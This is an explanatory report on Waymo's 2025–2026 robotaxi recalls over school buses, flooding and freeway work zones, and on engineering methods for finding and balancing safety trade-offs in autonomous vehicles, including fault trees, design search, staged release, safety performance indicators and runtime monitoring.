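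The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes determined that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the way. The change to prediction exposed a conflict between two planning goals, which shows how an update to one component can break behaviour that depends on another. The filing gives no accuracy figures, so it is not known whether the new predictions were better on average.

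Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix that stopped cars from prioritizing moving out of the way over staying stopped. It linked the defect to 12 citations for events between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

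The citation rate gives an estimate of how much test driving it would have taken to find the problem. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet covered about 14 million miles in the seven weeks of citations, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. A test would have needed about 3.5 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering at least one such case. That is nearly two weeks of driving by the whole fleet, or around four months for a staged release to a tenth of the cars. The defect probably occurred more often than the police or school cameras recorded it, which would shorten these times. A simulation with many school-bus stops could have found the problem much faster, if someone had thought to repeat those scenes after a change to prediction.

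Violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) says the school district in Austin, Texas, reported a 20th citation by 1 December 2025 and complained that it came after the update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

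The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix doesn't show that violations became more frequent, because the defective release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and later incidents had much longer to accumulate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, the later incidents that led to citations fell within a few months of the fix. They still show that the fix didn't fully prevent the cars from passing stopped buses.

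At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Asking a person is supposed to make doubtful decisions safer, but here it led a car that had correctly stopped to drive on.

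Waymo itself documents the conflict between staying stopped and not blocking other vehicles in the original defect. For the incidents after the fix, a conflict is only one possible explanation, and NHTSA opened its query partly to find the causes.

### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in 3,791 vehicles that meant a car might slow but not stop after detecting such water on faster roads.

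The car detected the water, so the fault lay in its response. The filing does not present the choice to slow down rather than stop as a trade-off, though it may have been one. Stopping on a fast road exposes a car to traffic from behind, and most wet patches are harmless, so a car that stopped for every one would rarely finish a trip in the rain. Slowing down is enough for puddles but not for floods. Alternatively, the engineers may not have specified a correct response to deep water at that speed, in which case the defect was an omission rather than a trade-off.

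The interim remedy reduced availability to improve safety. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain by changing its maps and adding weather restrictions, so that cars would avoid places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions don't require the software to judge the depth of the water, but they cancel trips on which the road would have been clear. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, the final remedy was still under development.

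The restrictions may not have been enough. In May, according to CBS News, the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas, giving up all availability there, because its cars were entering flooded streets.

### Waymo and freeway work zones

Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

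Each cause needs its own fix. If a car doesn't recognise a work zone, engineers have to improve its detection. If it recognises the zone but enters to get away from something else, they have to change how it weighs the two dangers.

The filing describes the first group of events as recognition failures. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix that they had not recognised. In the second group, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo gave both failed recognition and a trade-off with avoiding other hazards as possible causes of the May events. The filing doesn't establish how many of the seven cars the trade-off affected, or which other hazards they were avoiding.

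These 13 entries happened on only three days, which shows how strongly such errors can cluster. A fleet could pass safely for weeks and then fail several times in one night after a road crew placed its cones in an arrangement the software could not handle.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events. Its software update improved recognition of work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Slowing down in uncertain cases is also a trade-off, because a false alarm leaves a car driving slowly on a fast road. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

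The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones.

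Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market but continued tests with trained staff behind the wheel. It said the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It had also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The state's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

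The November entries may have happened because the new priorities were still wrong, the cars again failed to recognise a work zone, or they met an arrangement the update didn't cover. Neither the department nor Waymo named a trade-off as the cause in its statements. The attempt to pass the patrol vehicles may be a separate fault, although the June update was also supposed to improve how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it might be in a construction zone.

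### Waymo's overall crash record

Waymo usually answers criticism by citing its crash record. In late 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) noted that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. By November 2026 the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter.

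Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, but an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that crashes per million miles were falling.

This record is compatible with the recalls, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a defect that most human drivers would not share. People also make some of the same mistakes. In the Austin case of 12 January, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and only one belonged to Waymo.

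A crash record is a poor way to find new conflicts, because many dangerous errors don't end in a crash. The 12 cited school-bus violations caused no collisions, so they add nothing to the crash rate. They are also too few to show that such violations are harmless. With no collisions in 12 violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a collision per violation is 22%.

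## Methods for finding conflicts and choosing a balance

A team that waits for crashes or citations finds a conflict only after the conflict has put people at risk. It can find conflicts earlier by setting a limit on each kind of failure, testing which designs exceed any of these limits, and choosing among the rest. It then has to keep checking that choice after release.

### From a safety target to error limits

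A safety target, such as at most one failure in a given number of operating hours, usually covers a whole function. Engineers can divide it among components with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, and each is improbable, the probability of the event is roughly the sum of their probabilities, so the limits on the separate failures must add up to no more than the limit on the event.

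Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, worked through an example for an aircraft emergency braking system that looks for "No Entry" signs during taxiing. The system can warn the pilots or brake, but Pai analysed only the warning. Pilots also look for the signs themselves, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance permits once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier assessment had allowed 4 failures in 10,000 flights from missed signs. Assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, the assessment halved this to 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

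In Pai's fault tree, sign detection can malfunction by confirming a sign that isn't there or by failing to confirm one that is. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if at least k of them contain a detection. If the network misses the sign in a single image with probability m, and the images are independent, the chance of not confirming it is

Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)^(12 − i), summed from i = 13 − k to 12.

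Pai chose k = 6, which allows a single-image miss rate m of at most about 12.4%. He then required m to be no more than 10%, which means a recall of at least 90% on single images. At a 10% miss rate, the system would miss a sign in about 0.5 out of every 10,000 operations, a quarter of the limit.

Pai derived no limit for false signs, and he acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic. The same formula can supply one. At 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking take up 66 of the 85 metres from which the system must detect a sign. That leaves 1.2 seconds for the 12 images. Ten minutes of taxiing then contain about 500 such windows, any of which could produce a false confirmation. If each kind of error may occur in 2 of 10,000 operations, the highest permitted rates per image are:

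| Detections needed, out of 12 | Missed signs | False signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 17% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 12% | 2.8% |
| 7 | 8% | 4.8% |

Requiring more detections loosens the limit on false signs and tightens the limit on missed signs. The network has to meet both limits in the same row of the table, so a team can rule out networks before building the rest of the system.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that successive images are independent. Suppose low sun hides the sign in all 12 images in one operation out of 1,000. The miss rate per image rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but these operations alone cause five times the permitted number of failures. Pai accepts that successive images aren't independent but argues that engineers may still use the assumption to set requirements, as long as they verify the system on realistic sequences.

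The sequence test is therefore the decisive one. Supporting a limit of 2 in 10,000 would take about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, by the rule of three. Pai also calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. Those images would have to come from many different approaches, since ten frames of the same sign provide little more information than one.

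A fault tree can also show which error deserves more attention. *Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System*, a 2015 paper on small drones, describes a tree in which a false alarm and a missed emergency can each lead to a crash if something else fails. The drone itself is more likely to fail than its recovery system, so the developers concentrated on software defects that could cause missed emergencies.

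But a fault tree contains only causes someone thought of. It would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus conflict, in which two planning rules worked as designed until a new forecaster made them compete. Finding that kind of conflict requires experiments.

### Testing for conflicts

The simplest experiment changes one design choice, keeps everything else fixed and records every measure, including those the change isn't supposed to affect. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, did this for the size of the images given to a small YOLOv7 network, which had 250 milliseconds per image on a low-power processor. The network overlooked objects in small images and often failed to process large ones in time, and either failure meant that the car didn't brake. An engineer who measured only accuracy would have chosen an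 image size that was too large.

Averages can hide a conflict between conditions. Suppose a team tests an old and a new detector on 1,000 pedestrians:

| Detector | Recall by day (900 pedestrians) | Recall at night (100 pedestrians) | Overall recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 96% | 86% | 95% |
| New | 98% | 78% | 96% |

The new detector has better overall recall, but its recall for pedestrians at night is 8 points lower. The night group has only 100 pedestrians, so the drop could be due to chance, and the team needs more night scenes before it draws a conclusion. Checking many groups also produces false positives. Among 40 groups with no real change, about two would still show a significant difference at the 5% level.

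Fault injection tests how an error in one component affects the others. Engineers choose a fault, such as a delayed frame or a wrong label, introduce it at several strengths and record what the rest of the system does. Chahine and colleagues used it to compare the effects of delayed and noisy sensor data.

The same method might have exposed the main fault in Uber's test car, whose forecaster discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time the perception software changed her label. Engineers could have revealed this by making the software switch a pedestrian's label every few frames. However, someone has to think of a fault before testing for it, and an artificial fault may not resemble a real one.

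These experiments are cheapest in simulation, but a simulator may leave out the timing or sensor behaviour that causes a conflict. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that practitioners combine simulation with tests on hardware, proving grounds and public roads. Nearly all participants described testing at several levels, from a software model to the whole vehicle.

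### Searching for better designs

Changing one choice at a time misses interactions. Yuhas and Easwaran added an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to their braking system, so that the car would also brake for unfamiliar images. Both networks ran on the same processor, and a larger OOD detector left less time for YOLO. They measured each design by

risk = 3 × P(no braking for a hazard) + 1 × P(braking without a hazard).

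The weights reflect their judgement that a missed hazard can lead to a head-on collision and needless braking to a collision from behind. The search, a form of Bayesian optimisation, works as follows:

1. Divide the possible designs into regions, then train and test a few designs in each.
2. Fit a statistical model that estimates the risk of untested designs and the uncertainty of each estimate.
3. Train the design with the greatest expected improvement and try every threshold on its recorded scores, which requires no retraining.
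4. Discard the design if it uses more processor time than the original system.
5. Repeat until the risk stops falling.

This reached the lowest risk within 30 rounds in three-quarters of trials, faster than trying designs from a grid. At four images a second, the results were:

| System | YOLO image size | YOLO threshold | Processor use | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO alone | 192 × 192 | 0.20 | 92.5% | 0.634 |
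| YOLO and OOD detector | 160 × 160 | 0.14 | 92.3% | 0.210 |

The risk fell by two-thirds, from 0.634 to 0.210. The 42.3% in the paper's abstract matches the absolute drop. The best settings for YOLO changed once the monitor was added, so a team that tuned each network separately would have missed this design. At three images a second, the extra time brought no further improvement, and at five, no design met the time limit.

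The winning design would still brake needlessly too often to be usable on a road. Yuhas and Easwaran report that needless braking caused most of the remaining risk. Since needless braking has a weight of 1, it must have occurred in more than 10% of images, or more than once every 2.5 seconds on average. The data contained equal numbers of images at ten levels of simulated rain, eight of which counted as unfamiliar. If the test images had a similar mix, the mix favoured a detector that brakes for unfamiliar scenes. The calculation also treats the two networks' errors as independent, although heavy rain can affect both networks.

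Adding the measures into one score has a more general drawback. Consider three designs:

| Design | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 | False alarms per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

All three are on the Pareto front. A weighted sum scores each one as w times its missed pedestrians plus its false alarms. A has the lowest score when w is above 1, and C does when w is below 1. At w = 1, A and C tie at 11, while B scores 12. B never has the lowest score at any weight because it lies above the straight line between A and C on a plot of missed pedestrians against false alarms.

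The team can select B by setting a constraint of at most seven false alarms an hour and then minimising missed pedestrians. Repeating the search with different limits can trace the whole front, including parts that a weighted sum skips.

B is useful when the team has to choose one design for all conditions, or when a limit applies at every moment and not just on average. But if the car could use A half the time and C the other half, it would average 5.5 on each measure, better than B on both.

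The Pareto front narrows the choice less as measures are added. If the measures are unrelated, about 5 of 100 designs will be on the front with two measures, and about 44 with five. A team can keep the search manageable by turning most measures into limits, such as a maximum processing time, and exploring the front for the remaining two or three.

### Choosing a threshold or design

Where regulation or a fault tree limits the rate of one error, the team can choose the design that minimises the other error within that limit. The team does not need to estimate how bad each error is, but it does need a margin, because a design whose measured error rate is exactly at the limit has roughly an even chance of a true rate above it. For example, Pai's requirement was 10%, although the formula allowed 12.4%.

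A limit can also exclude a much better design that barely violates it. Suppose one design finds 95% of pedestrians with 1.0 false alarms an hour, and another finds 98% with 1.05. A limit of 1.0 excludes the second design, so the team should look at designs just beyond each limit and ask whether the limit was meant to be that strict.

If no limit settles the choice, the team can compare the expected harm of each design, as in the rule for when to brake. The team rarely knows exactly how many times more harmful a miss is than a false alarm, but a rough range may be enough. Suppose that in a million kilometres one design misses 2 hazards and raises 400 false alarms, while another misses 5 and raises 100. The first is better if a miss is more than 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If everyone involved puts the ratio between 200 and 2,000, they can agree on the first design without agreeing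 on the exact ratio. If their estimates run from 20 to 500, some will favour each design, and they have to resolve the disagreement.

A single threshold also applies the same compromise to very different roads. Suppose a car spends half its time in town, where it encounters 95% of its pedestrians, and half on motorways. If it uses design A in town and design C on motorways, it misses 1.45 pedestrians per 1,000 and raises 5.5 false alarms an hour, both lower than with design B.

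The threshold can also depend on speed or on whether a lorry is close behind. But if the car classifies its surroundings incorrectly, it uses the wrong threshold. The team also has to test each threshold and the changes between them. For instance, a car that switches back and forth at the edge of a town may start braking under one threshold and release the brake under the other.

Before accepting these compromises, the team should check whether a different design would ease the conflict. Separating two kinds of uncertainty eased it in OOD detection, and the extra lane information in Synergistic Simplex eased the conflict over unneeded stops.

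### Who should set the weights

A threshold may benefit some people and harm others. Missed detections mainly endanger pedestrians and cyclists. False braking can injure riders and people in the car behind, and it loses the operator customers. When Uber suppressed hard braking for one second, it reduced sudden stops for the people in and behind the car but left less time to brake for someone in front of it.

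A weighted total of injuries leaves out who is hurt and who agreed to the risk. Suppose a lower threshold prevents three injuries to pedestrians and causes four to people in following cars. With equal weights, the change looks harmful. If pedestrian injuries are typically severe enough to count double, it looks beneficial.

Standards don't prescribe a balance. UL, which publishes the UL 4600 safety standard for autonomous products, states that the standard sets no acceptable levels of risk and no requirements for ethical release decisions. Developers often choose the weights themselves. Yuhas and Easwaran chose weights of 3 and 1 for a research project, and a company has to make similar judgements about its own fleet.

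Waymo (2025) published twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a release is ready, and said the industry had no consensus on how to make this decision. In the company's paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe the decision as an assessment of the risk that remains with each new deployment. According to the company's post, reprinted by CleanTechnica as *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), Waymo combines qualitative and quantitative evidence because no single metric is enough.

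Publishing the criteria makes it easier for outsiders to question them, but the company still judges its own product. Two months later, it released software that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. That is a reason not to let developers decide alone, though it doesn't prove the criteria are bad, since no approval process finds every defect.

A public authority could sensibly set a maximum risk for each group, such as pedestrians, riders and people in other cars, and leave the developer, which has the detailed data, to choose the best design within those limits. Separate limits would prevent a company from offsetting harm to pedestrians with a smoother ride for its customers. A natural starting point is the risk that each group already faces from human drivers, but this could mean accepting the high risk that pedestrians face today. Measuring each group's risk separately would also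 take far more driving than measuring an average.

### Silent running and staged release

Even a carefully chosen design can behave unexpectedly on real roads, so teams can test it in shadow mode, also called silent running. The new software receives live sensor data and records what it would have done while the old software still controls the vehicle. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after offline tests, simulator stress tests and replayed operation, and before a limited "canary" release. Full release follows once the team has tested its monitoring and its ability to return to the old version.

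Silent running can find faults that isolated tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a physical body such as a robot. Of the faulty behaviour found before activation, isolated tests found 60% and silent running found the other 40%. Unstable repetition of failed actions appeared only in silent running, where the agent had to handle live timing. Isolated tests found every case where the agent had become worse at recovering from errors, so silent running wouldn't have replaced them.

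Running Waymo's new software silently alongside the old version could have shown the new version choosing to pass a school bus while the old one stayed stopped. But if the two versions disagreed once every 100 miles, the 3.5 million miles needed for a good chance of catching the defect would have produced 35,000 disagreements, about three of them involving the defect. The team would need to sort the disagreements by possible harm, for example by putting those near school buses first.

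Like open-loop tests, silent running can't show how other drivers would react to the new software's decisions. A staged release removes this limit by letting the new software control a few vehicles.

A smaller first stage means that a defect is found later on average but causes less harm. Suppose a defect causes one incident per million miles, the whole fleet drives 2 million miles a week, and the team needs two weeks after the first incident to withdraw the software. With a full release, the first incident comes after half a week on average, and about four more follow before the withdrawal. With a release to a tenth of the fleet, the first incident comes after five weeks on average, and only 0.4 more are expected before the withdrawal.

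### Safety performance indicators

After full release, the team has to check whether the system's safety case still holds. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

UL 4600 requires developers to attach safety performance indicators to this argument. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is linked to a claim. For example, the claim that a car gives cyclists enough room might depend on how often it passes within 1.5 metres of one. If the rate exceeds its threshold, the claim no longer holds and the team has to respond.

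Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that the standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Lagging indicators alone don't satisfy the standard. For example, Waymo's school-bus violations would have shown up in a count of stop arms passed but not in a count of crashes.

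The team can respond by lowering speed, shrinking the operating area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. These restrictions reduce availability, as they did when Waymo kept its cars away from roads at risk of flooding. The team may also have to update the software or the safety case.

A claim can be false even though its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, a passing-distance indicator won't show that a car often cuts in front of cyclists after passing them at a safe distance. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-indicators" that check the indicators. One counts losses that occurred without any earlier violation of a lower-level indicator. This can reveal a gap in coverage, but only after a loss has occurred.

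Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, tested a set of indicators in the CARLA simulator with two driving systems. A module that used the indicators recognised hazards such as driving too close to the car ahead, but it also missed some and raised false alarms. He concluded that engineers have to tune the thresholds to the driving system, which again means trading false alarms against misses.

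### Monitoring requirements from a safety case

Teams often monitor whatever data happen to be available. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose deriving the requirements from the safety case:

1. Take each claim, piece of evidence and assumption in the argument.
2. Ask what could happen during operation that would make it wrong.
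3. Decide what evidence would reveal this.
4. Specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value triggers a review.

They give these examples for a car's object detection:

| What the team monitors | Trigger |
| --- | --- |
| Pedestrians missed across the fleet | Rate per 1,000 miles is more than 10% above the rate in tests |
| Camera images | Images fall outside the range covered by tests |
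| Camera calibration | More than six months have passed since the last one |
| Software version | The car runs a version that nobody has approved |

After a trigger, the team looks for the affected parts of the safety case. It may be able to show that the risk is still acceptable, for example because another sensor detects the pedestrians that the camera misses. Otherwise, the team has to restrict or change the system. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with an example car and have not evaluated it in the field.

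Suppose the trigger for missed pedestrians fires when the miss rate rises more than 10% above the rate in tests. If that rate was 20 misses per 1,000 miles and misses are independent, chance alone would push the count above 22 in about 28% of 1,000-mile samples. Over 100,000 miles, chance would almost never raise the rate by 10%, but the fleet would have missed about 2,000 pedestrians by then. A larger sample makes the alarm more reliable but delays it, just as extra frames do for a detector.

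Missed detections are also hard to count, because a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian can't record the miss. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) note that engineers can't measure the probability of a missed detection directly during operation, and suggest substitutes such as the network's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. In their process, safety engineers specify what needs monitoring, and the experts who build each function propose the substitute measurements.

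The software trigger responds only to unapproved versions, so it would have missed the Waymo release that exposed the school-bus conflict, which was an ordinary company release. A stricter trigger would require a review whenever an update changes a component that a claim relies on, even if the claim is about another component. Under that rule, a new forecaster would have required engineers to repeat the planner's school-bus tests. Every update would need more testing, and most of that testing would find nothing.

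Monitors on a car can also help engineers improve the next version. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, built two monitors and tested them on vehicles. One compares the outputs of several perception models, and the other looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When either raises an alarm, the car records the event for engineers to use in testing and retraining.

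The test vehicles in a related project produced about 33 gigabytes of data per kilometre, so recording everything is impractical. But if all the models miss the same pedestrian and nothing in the scene looks unfamiliar, the monitors raise no alarm and trigger no recording. Saving a random sample of ordinary driving as well would give engineers a chance to find such failures.
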